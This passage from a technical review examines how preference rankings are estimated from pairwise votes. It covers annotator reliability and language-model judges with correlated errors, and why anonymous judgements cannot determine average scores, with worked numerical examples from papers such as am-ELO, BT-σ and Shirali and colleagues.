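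However, the prior can't replace evidence about individual annotators. After three clear pairs, the average estimated reliability would be 0.73 for spammers and 0.80 for annotators whose true reliability is 0.8. Telling the two groups apart takes more judgements from each annotator. After 50 pairs, the averages would be 0.55 and 0.80.

With enough annotators, an analyst can learn the prior on reliability from short records. Suppose everyone judges two clear pairs. If all annotators have a reliability of 0.8, 64% will get both right, compared with 66% if half have a reliability of 0.95 and half 0.65. Ten thousand annotators would be enough to detect this difference, but in the mixed group, a person who got both pairs right would still have only a 68% chance of belonging to the better half. An analyst could instead learn the prior from people who judge often, but it would describe occasional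 annotators correctly only if reliability were distributed the same way among them.

### am-ELO and 42 frequent voters

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, fitted a reliability model to votes from Chatbot Arena, where most annotators cast few votes. In the Elo formula, a constant sets how strongly a difference in scores affects the chance of winning. Liu and colleagues replaced this constant with a number θ_k for each annotator, which multiplies the gap between two models' scores. This gives the discrimination model described earlier, with θ_k as the discrimination. The idea comes from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics in which some test questions separate strong from weak students better than others. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

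As before, the data can't fix the scale of the scores or distinguish a ranking from its mirror image. So after each fitting step, am-ELO divides the θs by their total, making them sum to 1. This fixes the scale and rules out the mirror image, whose θs would sum to −1. When Liu and colleagues ran the algorithm without this constraint from five random starting points, two runs ranked the models in one order and three in the reverse order. With the constraint, the runs settled on the same ranking.

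The researchers justify the constraint by assuming that most annotators vote responsibly. But the constraint assumes that the θs have a positive sum, which a responsible majority doesn't guarantee. If four annotators have a θ of 1 and a fifth has a θ of −5, the sum is −1, and dividing by it would change every sign and reverse the ranking. Such extreme values are most likely for annotators who have voted only a few times. If someone has voted three times, always against the ranking, the likelihood keeps rising as their θ falls towards minus infinity.

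Liu and colleagues also propose a filtering rule for running a leaderboard. Whenever new votes arrive, the platform sets aside annotators with too few votes until they have cast more. It then fits am-ELO and warns or excludes annotators whose θ is below a threshold. The researchers suggest that a platform could also reward annotators in proportion to θ. Since θ measures agreement with the overall ranking, the filter would exclude some careful voters with minority tastes, and the rewards would encourage people to vote for the answer they expect others to prefer.

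Requiring a minimum number of votes per annotator can exclude most of the votes. Liu and colleagues used 33,000 conversations with votes, which Chatbot Arena collected from 13,000 IP addresses between April and June 2023, or about 2.5 votes per address. They kept only annotators with at least 50 votes, which left 42 annotators (about one address in 300) and 4,321 votes on 20 models (13% of the votes). These annotators gave 103 votes each on average, while the remaining addresses gave about 2.2 each.

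On these 4,321 votes, the researchers compared am-ELO with m-ELO, which is essentially an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. They scored each method's predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen win gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC rose from 0.750 for m-ELO to 0.758 for am-ELO. The reported uncertainty on each figure is about 0.007, nearly as large as the gain, so modelling the annotators improved the predictions slightly at best.

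It also had little effect on the ranking. Liu and colleagues discuss one disagreement in detail, in which traditional Elo put Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B and am-ELO put Vicuna-7B first. But m-ELO also put Vicuna-7B first, so the change came from fitting all the votes at once, not from allowing for differences between annotators.

am-ELO had a clearer advantage in the simulations. The researchers altered the votes of up to half of the annotators in four ways: they reversed every win, turned every vote into a tie, turned each win at random into a tie or a loss, or mixed these three. Turning votes into ties hardly changed the rankings. In the other three cases, am-ELO's rankings disagreed with the original ranking only about 30% as much as the other methods' rankings did. am-ELO also identified the altered annotators with F1 scores of 90 to 95%, which means it found most of them and rarely flagged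 anyone else.

None of these alterations imitates a true spammer, because each turns every original win into a tie or a loss. Even the "random" version therefore contains more votes against the ranking than for it. An annotator who tosses a coin agrees with the ranking about half the time, and their estimated θ is about as likely to be above zero as below it, so a threshold of zero would miss about half of these annotators. The researchers' stricter threshold of 0.005, about a fifth of the average θ among 42 annotators, would catch more of them.

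The tests also provide very little information about the voters whom the filter removed. Liu and colleagues say that annotators with few records tend to give less reliable results, but a short record mainly makes the estimate of a person's reliability uncertain and doesn't make the person careless. Occasional voters may be more or less careful than the 42, and they may ask different questions. Some of the 42 may be groups, since people in an office or university can share one IP address.

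A leaderboard that applied the filter to the 2023 data would also lose precision. With 13% of the votes, the standard errors of the scores would be about 2.8 times as large. Each remaining vote would have to carry more than seven times as much information to make up for this, and an AUC gain of 0.008 is no reason to expect that. It would probably be better to keep all the votes and estimate a separate θ for each frequent voter and a common one for everyone else, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

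### Language models as frequent annotators

A project that uses language models as judges doesn't need to discard any of them for having given too few judgements. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, used eight small open-weight models as judges, each with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their statistical model, BT-σ, divides the gap between two items' scores by a number σ for each judge. A judge with a small σ distinguishes more sharply between items, and 1/σ is the judge's discrimination.

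BT-σ also uses the judge's probabilities, not just its final choice. If a judge gives item i a 0.7 probability of being better than item j, the model counts this as 0.7 of a vote for i and 0.3 for j. Before fitting, the researchers average the probabilities from both item orders to reduce position bias.

Without a σ for each judge, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the judges' probabilities gives the same scores as fitting it to their averages, so a judge that is close to guessing counts as much as a reliable one. BT-σ estimates the scores and the σs together, without human labels.

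The main tests used SummEval, with 16 summaries of each of 100 articles, and Topical-Chat, with six replies in each of 60 conversations. Every judge compared every pair in both orders, so on SummEval each judge gave 24,000 judgements for each of four qualities, including coherence and relevance. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking and the human scores, averaged over the four qualities. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

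| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Crowd-BT, choices only | 0.484 | Not tested |
| BT-σ, choices only | 0.483 | 0.602 |
| Bradley-Terry, probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-σ, probabilities | 0.505 | 0.599 |

With probabilities as input, estimating each judge's σ raised the correlation by 0.011 on SummEval and 0.014 on Topical-Chat, though BT-σ did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry on two of the eight qualities. On NovelEval, a set of search questions, the correlation rose from 0.453 to 0.469, but only after the researchers removed 14 of the 21 questions because the judges' answers to them were close to random.

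BT-σ also did slightly better than a method that used human labels to adjust each judge's probabilities. Its lead over Crowd-BT on SummEval seems to come from using probabilities instead of choices, because the two methods scored almost the same when both used only choices.

A single good judge almost matched the weighted jury on SummEval and beat it on Topical-Chat. Gemma-2-9B alone, with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, scored 0.504 on SummEval using its probabilities and 0.637 on Topical-Chat using its choices. On Topical-Chat, the choices-only version of BT-σ fell from 0.635 with three judges to 0.602 with all eight, which suggests that the weights did not fully compensate for the weaker judges.

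The σs contain some information about which judges are good. On SummEval, 1/σ correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge's own ranking matched the human scores. But it correlated at 0.90 with a measure of the judge's consistency, based on how rarely it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that always prefers the longer text would be perfectly consistent. As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, their method can't distinguish a consistent majority with a shared bias from a majority that is right.

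In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of discrimination parameter but fit it to choices. They require every discrimination to be positive, which excludes the mirror-image ranking, and set the average of their logarithms to zero, which fixes the scale. Their main addition is a proof that, as the data grow, the estimates approach the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution, which allows confidence intervals for the scores.

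In their simulations, 95% intervals from the judge-aware model contained the true scores about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model contained them less often, and coverage fell further with more data because the intervals shrank around the wrong values. The researchers conclude that ignoring differences between judges can make a ranking "more confidently wrong".

In the simulations, every judge was equally likely to see every pair. A better item therefore wins more often overall, whatever the mix of reliable and noisy judges, so with enough data the ordinary model still ranks the items correctly but misestimates the gaps between them. The ranking may also be wrong when different judges see different pairs or when the data are limited.

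The framework's results on real data are promising, though part of the improvement is within the margin of error. Ten judges made 10,000 comparisons of answers from Chatbot Arena. The ordinary model's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the ranking from human votes, and the judge-aware model's had 0.996. The judge-aware model ranked GPT-4 first, while the ordinary model ranked it third. But GPT-4's score was only 0.003 above Claude-v1's, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.21, so the two were practically tied for first.

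The largest test used 36,000 comparisons of 45 models by 18 judges, about 2,000 per judge. Confidence intervals averaged 0.185 wide with the judge-aware statistical model and 0.211 with the ordinary one. The judge-aware scores also covered a 17% narrower range, so their intervals were no smaller relative to the differences between the 45 models. The researchers nevertheless treat the narrower intervals as a gain in precision.

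The weights seem to help most when the judges vary widely in quality. Xu, Tan and colleagues combined six weaker judges with two stronger ones, and the estimated discriminations ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. The ordinary model's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.832 with a reference ranking, compared with 0.921 for the judge-aware model's. The reference came from fitting the judge-aware model to all the data, which gives that model an advantage. Still, the two judges the researchers had picked in advance as strong received the highest discriminations.

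When Xu, Tan and colleagues divided a small fixed number of comparisons among more language-model judges, the ranking sometimes got worse, because there were fewer comparisons from which to estimate each judge's discrimination. With a large total, more judges improved the ranking. This trade-off is milder than on a public website, since a project can usually ask its judges for more comparisons. The judges' discriminations also tended to be similar on MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, another set of model answers, so estimates from one project may be useful in the next.

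### When judges make the same mistakes

Both models assume that judges err independently once the scores and discriminations are fixed. Suppose each of nine judges is wrong on 30% of pairs. A majority vote is wrong on about 10% of pairs if their errors are independent, but on 30% if they all err on the same pairs, in which case eight of the nine judges add nothing. Estimating each judge's reliability wouldn't solve the problem, because judges that make the same mistakes agree with one another and so look reliable.

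*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) provides evidence on this assumption, although it doesn't fit either model. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the results. Five judges from three companies compared the answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles from 2025, each in both orders. The battles involved nine language models, and each battle had one human vote. The judging cost about $157, including a pilot.

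One hypothesis was that replacing the judge would leave the ranking mostly unchanged, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the voters'. The median was 0.67, and individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Nine models form 36 pairs, of which the lowest-scoring judge ordered fifteen differently from the voters and the highest-scoring judge ordered two differently.

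More judgements wouldn't have fixed the poor judges. For 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, Han and Kim tested how many verdicts a judge needed to reproduce that preference at least 95% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed 25 verdicts per pair on 22 of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna didn't reach 95% on 16 pairs with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Its low agreement may be due to the settings as well as the model, since Luna ran with its reasoning turned off.

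The researchers then tested the common safeguard of accepting a conclusion only if a judge from a second company confirms it. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right, by the voters' standard, on 7 of them. When either Haiku or Flash-Lite had to confirm its conclusions, 7 of the remaining 8 were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 pairs and wrong on the same one, so neither corrected the other. Without human votes, an analyst who saw two judges agree couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

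Han and Kim tested whether the three judges just described disagreed with the human voter independently of one another, using the 2,351 battles in which all three picked a winner. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

The researchers point out that this doesn't prove the judges share a bias, because the voter may have been wrong. Suppose voters pick the worse answer 25% of the time and three judges each pick it 15% of the time, all independently. All three judges would then disagree with the voter in 15.6% of battles, compared with the 3.4% predicted from their separate disagreement rates. Both figures are close to the observed ones. The real judges weren't equally good, so this can't be exactly what happened, but noisy voting could explain much of the result.

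Averages over many battles are more informative because one voter's mistake affects them less. For each company's models, Han and Kim compared a judge's average score with the voters' average, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. A positive number in the last five columns means the judge favoured the company's models more than voters did.

| Judge | Tau with voters' ranking | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
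|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Flash-Lite | 0.89 | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Luna | 0.17 | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.15 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite have nearly the same pattern, although they come from different companies. They may make fewer errors than individual voters. Voters put the Google and OpenAI models at the top and Anthropic's three at the bottom, and a judge with the same order but fewer errors would show larger differences between them.

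That explanation doesn't work for Opus, Sonnet and Luna. All three favoured Anthropic's models, which voters ranked last, over Mistral's and Alibaba's, which voters placed in the middle. Random errors by voters would shrink the differences between models but wouldn't reverse their order. Self-preference might account for Opus and Sonnet, but not for Luna, which is an OpenAI model. So three of the five judges disagreed with the voters in a similar way, and an aggregation model that assumes independent errors would treat their agreement as three separate pieces of evidence. It might then give less weight to Haiku and Flash-Lite, the two judges closest to the voters.

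The three judges weren't necessarily wrong. Han and Kim suggest that larger models such as Opus and Sonnet may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, which would make the disagreement partly a matter of taste. But a larger jury doesn't necessarily predict voters' preferences better. A simple majority of the five judges reached a tau of 0.78, lower than either Haiku or Flash-Lite achieved alone. Han and Kim also cite a study by Kohli on a different task, in which the panel members' errors were strongly correlated and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel.

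The study covers only nine models, and several of its conclusions depend heavily on Luna. The researchers dropped a sixth judge after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges, citing logistical reasons.

Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task. If one judge agrees with people on 70% of comparisons and another on 55%, about 80 labelled comparisons would make the difference twice its standard error, assuming the two judges' agreement with people is independent. Thousands of unlabelled judgements can't replace these labels, because they show only how well the judges agree with one another.

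## What anonymous judgements cannot determine

Suppose that item A gets 60% of the votes against item B. Each vote comes from a different person, and nobody recorded who voted. At least three quite different populations would produce this result. (The numerical examples that follow are original calculations, except where a paper is named.)

| Population | Share of votes for A |
|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 0.6 |
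| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 0.6 |
| 20% always choose A, the better item, and 80% toss a coin | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 |

Three different populations could each give A a 60% chance of getting each vote against B. In the first, nobody has a strong view. In the second, 40% of people would be disappointed by A every time. In the third, nobody prefers B, and most people can't tell the items apart or aren't trying. Someone choosing between A and B would want to know which population the votes came from. But the votes are independent draws, so any given sequence of them has the same probability under all three, and no statistical method can separate the populations, however many votes come in. A second vote from each person would help if it could be matched to the first, but anonymous data don't link votes.

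Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction they received, which varies when a dataset merges judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. Random error also fits the definition, since a lapse of attention can affect a judgement without being recorded. Anonymous judgements of a single pair therefore can't show whether different annotators hold different preferences or individual annotators are inconsistent.

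Judgements of other pairs sometimes help, because the scores have to be consistent across pairs. How much they help depends on who judges which pairs and on what the analyst assumes.

### Only the average reliability counts

Crowd-BT needs to know who made each judgement, but part of it survives without that information. Suppose annotators fall on pairs at random, so that the mix of careful and careless people is the same for every pair. Crowd-BT's formula is linear in the reliability η, so averaging over annotators replaces each person's η with the mean reliability m:

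P(a vote goes to i over j) = (1 − m) + (2m − 1)p,

where p is the Bradley-Terry probability. Nothing else about the annotators enters the formula. With m = 0.8, everyone may have a reliability of 0.8, or 60% may be perfect and 40% spammers, or 80% may be perfect and 20% completely reversed. Anonymous votes look the same in each case.

If m is above 0.5 and every pair is compared equally often, the fitted gaps between items are too small, but their order is correct. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such a balanced design, a Bradley-Terry fit with a small penalty ranks items by average win rate, which is higher for the better of any two items.

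With anonymous votes, the analyst cannot give careful annotators more weight. For two nearly equal items, the information in a vote from an annotator with reliability η is proportional to (2η − 1)², so the information lost can be calculated. The table compares anonymous votes with votes from annotators whose reliabilities are known exactly.

| Annotators, all with m = 0.8 | Anonymous votes needed for the same precision |
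|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.8 | 1.0 times as many |
| 60% perfect, 40% spammers | 1.7 times as many |
| 80% perfect, 20% reversed | 2.8 times as many |

More votes can make up for this loss, but not when m is 0.5. Then every pair splits evenly whatever the scores are, and the anonymous votes contain no information about the items. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, Crowd-BT recovered most of the order at this mean only because it used the identity of the annotator who made each judgement. If m is below 0.5, the anonymous ranking is reversed.

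The discrimination model doesn't reduce to a single number in this way, because the probability that the better item wins is not linear in discrimination. If half the annotators have a discrimination of 2 and half are spammers, the average is 1, but the better item wins only 74% of votes at a gap of 2, compared with 88% if everyone has a discrimination of 1. A balanced design still preserves the order of the items as long as no annotator has negative discrimination and some have positive discrimination.

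### A reversed ranking

When annotators compare only some pairs, careless errors can put items in the wrong order even though the majority is right on every pair compared. For example, four items, W, M, K and I, have true scores of 0, 2, 4 and 4.6. The mean reliability is 0.8, and annotators have compared only M with W, K with M, and I with W.

| Comparison | True gap | Share without errors | Share with m = 0.8 | Fitted gap |
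|---|---|---|---|---|
| M over W | 2.0 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| K over M | 2.0 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| I over W | 4.6 | 99.0% | 79.4% | 1.35 |

With W at zero, plain Bradley-Terry gives K a score of 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.97 (after rounding) and I a score of 1.35, so it ranks K above I, although I is better by 0.6. More votes would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong order.

The reversal happens because a 20% rate of careless errors stops any item from winning more than 80% of votes, so the fitted gap for a single comparison can't exceed log 4, or 1.39. This ceiling shrinks the large gap between I and W by more than two thirds. K's position depends on two smaller gaps, each of which shrinks by only about half. So an item compared only with a very weak opponent is at a disadvantage against one compared with opponents closer to its own level.

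If the analyst knew that m was 0.8, they could recover the true gaps by calculating p = (P − 0.2)/0.6 for each pair. But they can't determine m from these votes, because every value from just above 0.794 up to 1 reproduces all three shares exactly, each with a different set of scores. Even a close guess of m = 0.81 gives corrected scores of 3.78 for K and 3.63 for I, which is still the wrong order.

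### How cycles reveal the average reliability

The four items above form a chain, I–W–M–K, with no cycle, so the analyst can adjust each pair's gap separately to fit any assumed m. In a cycle, the gaps have to agree. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A must be 2 above C, and the estimated gaps may satisfy this only under the correct m.

For three items, write d for the margin on a pair, meaning the share of votes for the better item minus the share for the other. If A is best and C worst, the requirement that the gaps agree gives

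(2m − 1)² = d_AB × d_BC × d_AC / (d_AB + d_BC − d_AC).

With true gaps of 1, 1 and 2 and a mean reliability of 0.8, the margins are 0.2773, 0.2773 and 0.4570. The right-hand side is 0.36, so 2m − 1 is either 0.6 or −0.6 and m is either 0.8 or 0.2. The value 0.2 corresponds to the reversed ranking, which the analyst can rule out by assuming annotators are right more often than wrong.

Cycles don't always determine m. If A and B are equally good, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and every sufficiently large m fits. The same happens in a loop of four items if the two routes from the best item to the worst have the same pair of gaps.

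Even a useful cycle needs a lot of data. In the example, an analyst using plain Bradley-Terry gets a gap between A and C of 1.14 by adding the A-to-B and B-to-C gaps, and 0.99 from the direct comparison. For this difference to be twice its standard error, the analyst needs about 2,400 votes on each of the three pairs. That is enough to detect a problem with the plain model, but not to estimate m well.

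The calculation also depends on the logistic curve being exactly right. If flawless annotators instead followed the normal curve of the Thurstone model, with shares of 72.6%, 72.6% and 88.5%, the formula would give an impossible reliability of 1.04. Using the wrong curve can therefore make careless errors seem rarer or more common than they are.

### When annotators aren't spread at random

All of this assumes that the same mix of annotators judges every pair. The earlier example with votes of 20–10, 20–10 and 18–12 doesn't fit that assumption if the shares are taken as exact, because if m were the same for every pair and above 0.5, A's share would be larger against C than against B.

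Spammers concentrated on one pair shrink its margin, but partisans can reverse it. Suppose that ordinary annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, but 30% of the votes on this pair come from partisans who always choose B. A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. B takes the lead once partisans cast more than one vote in six. An analyst who knew the 30% figure could divide 42% by 0.7 to recover the ordinary annotators' 60%. But anonymous votes don't reveal that figure, because they would look the same if there were no partisans and ordinary annotators chose A 42% of the time.

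Comparing every pair equally often doesn't fix this. If a third item, C, is exactly as good as B and only ordinary annotators judge its pairs, A wins 60% of votes against C and B wins 50%. Averaged over both opponents, A's win rate is 51% and B's is 54%, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

Suppose anonymous votes show that A beats C, C ties with B, and B beats A. These results are inconsistent with any single ranking. With enough votes, the analyst would notice this but couldn't tell which pair caused it. Partisans of B or C might have distorted one of the results, or people might really have circular preferences. With annotator identities, the analyst could at least see whether the votes for B came from people who always chose B.

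Fang and colleagues explain that standard theoretical analyses of Bradley-Terry models treat the choice of which items to compare as independent of the items' scores, though the two may be linked in real networks. Annotators also need to be assigned at random, because a project that chooses pairs at random can still get a biased result if annotators decide which of those pairs to judge.

### Why votes don't reveal average scores

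So far, each item has had a true score, which annotators judged with some error. If tastes differ, each person has their own scores, and a project that needs one ranking has to combine them, for example by averaging. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of why someone might want an average. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather see other information than details of the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving the grant out helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who depend on it. Counting votes ignores the sizes of these effects, whereas averaging scores takes them into account.

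Three papers show that anonymous judgements can't in general determine this average. Their arguments share a simple structure:

1. Each person has a score for every item and chooses by a rule that depends only on the gap between the two scores.
2. Each judgement comes from a person drawn at random, and the data neither identify that person nor link their judgements.
3. The chance of a vote for A over B therefore depends on the population only through people's average probability of choosing A.
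4. Two populations can have the same average probability for every pair but different average scores.
5. Any algorithm receives the same data from both populations, so it can't be right about both.

Even with only two items, anonymous votes cannot determine which one people value more on average. Suppose the probability that a person chooses A over B is a logistic function of the gap between the values they assign to the two. If 60% of people have a gap of +3 in favour of A and 40% have a gap of −6, the first group chooses A 95.3% of the time and the second 0.2% of the time, so A gets 57.3% of the votes. The average gap is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, which favours B. But A would also get 57.3% if everyone had a gap of +0.29, which favours A. The vote share can be the same because the logistic curve flattens out, so someone with a gap of −6 votes for B only slightly more often than someone with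 a gap of −3.

The papers differ in what they assume about people's choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues as having two items and two types of people, who always choose the item they score higher. Under that rule, a person votes the same way whether the gap between the two scores is 1 or 100, so even annotator identity wouldn't reveal the size of the gap. The size affects votes only when people sometimes choose the item they like less.

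Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model. They prove that with two annotators, each equally likely to have made any given judgement, an algorithm's scores can be arbitrarily far from the true average scores, even if the observed share for every pair is exactly right. The table illustrates this with two equally common types of annotator and a 60% share for A.

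| First type chooses A | Second type chooses A | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 21% | 1.64 |
| 99.99% | 20.01% | 3.91 |

The average gap is positive in every row but has no upper limit. With two equally common types, the item with more votes always has the higher average score, so anonymous judgements can determine which of two items scores higher on average but not by how much. When the types are not equally common, the judgements may not determine even the order, as in the example with 60% and 40%.

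In Proposition 5.1, Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking of items by average score isn't learnable from anonymous judgements. The result applies to any continuous choice rule, with at least two items and two types of people. They call a ranking learnable if some fixed number of judgements lets an algorithm find it more often than chance would. That number may depend on the average scores and on how far above chance the algorithm must be, but not on how people's scores vary around the average.

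Their first proof multiplies everyone's scores by a number γ, then adds enough indifferent people, who vote at random, to make the original people only 1/γ of the total. The average scores stay the same, but as γ grows, the votes on every pair approach an even split. The table starts with a population in which everyone prefers A by 1. The last column gives the number of votes at which A's lead over an even split would be twice its standard error.

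| People with a preference | Their gap | Average gap | Votes for A | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 15 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 55.0% | 400 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 50.5% | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 50.05% | 4 million |

The average gap is 1 in every row, so if the ranking were learnable, some fixed number of votes would be enough for every row, however long the table became. Shirali and colleagues complete the proof by taking the limit, where the votes are pure coin tosses. The algorithm would have to answer "A first" more than half the time on these votes, because they are the limit of votes from populations that prefer A. By the same argument for populations that prefer B, it would also have to answer "B first" more than half the time, which is impossible.

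This proof rules out a guaranteed sample size, but in each row of the table, enough votes would still show that A leads. The failure is stronger for the two populations with average gaps of −0.6 and +0.29. Their votes have the same distribution, so no number of votes can distinguish them.

They show in Proposition 5.2 that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of the gap across people, which measures how much people disagree, from anonymous data. An M-estimator, such as maximum likelihood, picks the value that minimizes a sum of one term per judgement. On average, each term depends on the population only through the pooled probability of choosing one item over the other, so the estimate can't reflect anything else. In the example with a 57.3% share, the variance is 19.4 in the divided population and zero in the uniform one.

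### Is the average score the right target?

These results matter only to someone who wants the average score, which Shirali and colleagues argue is the natural choice. Adding 10 to all of one person's scores changes none of that person's choices, so it should not change the combined ranking either. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement. It rules out, for example, ranking items by their lowest score from any person. Giving everyone equal weight then leads to the plain average.

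The argument is sound within its limits, but it treats a person's scores as a measure of how much they care. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the estimated gap between two items' scores is large when someone chooses the same item almost every time. A careful reader will do this more often than a distracted one with equally strong feelings, and so will count for more in the average. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine people's preferences is a social and policy question, and that in some cases it may be doubtful whether a person has such scores.

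If a project wants to measure popularity and its voters are a random sample of the relevant people, anonymous votes are enough to estimate what share of choices each item would win against each other item. The project still has to decide how to turn those shares into a ranking.

### What the fitted ranking measures

When tastes differ and pairs are drawn uniformly, the Bradley-Terry ranking orders items by average win rate rather than by average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this the Borda count, after a voting rule. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to uneven sampling, where an item's average win rate is weighted towards the items it is compared with most often. The ranking then depends on which items the project chose to compare, as well as on what people think of them.

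They give an example with three replies and two equally common types of people.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's score | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's score | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average score | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The project samples replies 1 and 2 equally often and reply 3 rarely. If reply 3 makes up 2% of the sampled replies, the fitted ranking puts reply 2 above reply 1. If it makes up 4%, the ranking puts reply 1 above reply 2. In a direct comparison, reply 2 wins by 50.2% to 49.8%, because the two types almost cancel out. Against reply 3, reply 1 wins 57.5% of the votes and reply 2 wins 52.0%, so a few more comparisons with reply 3 are enough to move reply 1 above reply 2. Nobody in this example is careless, every pair is compared, and the result holds with unlimited data.

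The Borda count can also favour compromises. In another of their examples, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average score, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A company that has to send everyone the same summary might be happy with one that few people hate.

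Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling matters with realistic preferences, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each group's scores for the possible answers and calculated the Borda ranking under different ways of sampling the answers. Changing the sampling could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough.

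For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, the Borda count put the third of the four answers first, although it was the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. By average score, the fourth answer, "not at all likely", came first. The respondents chose from a list and never compared answers in pairs, so these results were calculated from a model.

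Anonymity may have a moderate effect on a trained reward model. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and labelled each pair of chatbot replies with the choice of one type picked at random. A reward model trained on these anonymous choices agreed with the true average score on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on choices that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. Anonymity therefore seems to have added about 4 percentage points of error to the 6% that remained even with much better information. Real preferences are more complicated than these three preferences about length, so the loss could be larger or smaller.

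### Two types and five items

The impossibility results seem to conflict with a theorem in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). A mixture of two Bradley-Terry models describes a population with two types of people, each with its own scores:

P(a vote goes to i over j) = w × P₁(i beats j) + (1 − w) × P₂(i beats j),

where w is the first type's share of the population. Zhang and colleagues prove that with five or more items, the exact vote shares for all pairs almost always determine w and both sets of scores. The only ambiguity is which type to call the first. The average score of each item then follows, although nobody knows who cast any of the votes.

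Five items might be enough, judging by the number of equations and unknowns. Each pair provides one equation. The unknowns are w and, for each type, the scores of all the items except one, whose score is set to zero.

| Items | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

With four items or fewer, there are too few equations, so many different populations fit the same votes. With five, there are enough equations for a unique solution to be possible in general, but counting them doesn't prove that the solution is unique. Zhang and colleagues prove this for nearly all five-item mixtures by turning the equations into polynomials. A general result from algebraic geometry means they need to check only one suitable case, which they do by computer. They then extend the proof to more items by adding them one at a time.

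Procaccia and colleagues say their theorem doesn't contradict the one by Zhang and colleagues, because the latter requires enough items. The number of types and the choice rule also matter.

| Result | Items | Types of people | How each person chooses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | 2 | 2 | Always the higher-scoring item | Average scores not determined |
| Procaccia and colleagues | 2 or more | 2, equally common | Bradley-Terry | Error in average scores has no limit |
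| Shirali and colleagues | 2 or more | 2 or more | Any continuous rule | No fixed number of votes reveals the order |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 or more, all pairs compared | Exactly 2, in unknown shares | Bradley-Terry | Both types' scores determined, with rare exceptions |

The theorem also limits how to read Proposition 5.2. The maximum likelihood estimator for a two-type mixture is an M-estimator, and where the mixture is identifiable, the fitted scores would show how much people disagree. The proposition therefore makes sense as a statement about populations of unrestricted form. Shirali and colleagues say that methods with additional assumptions might identify types from anonymous data.

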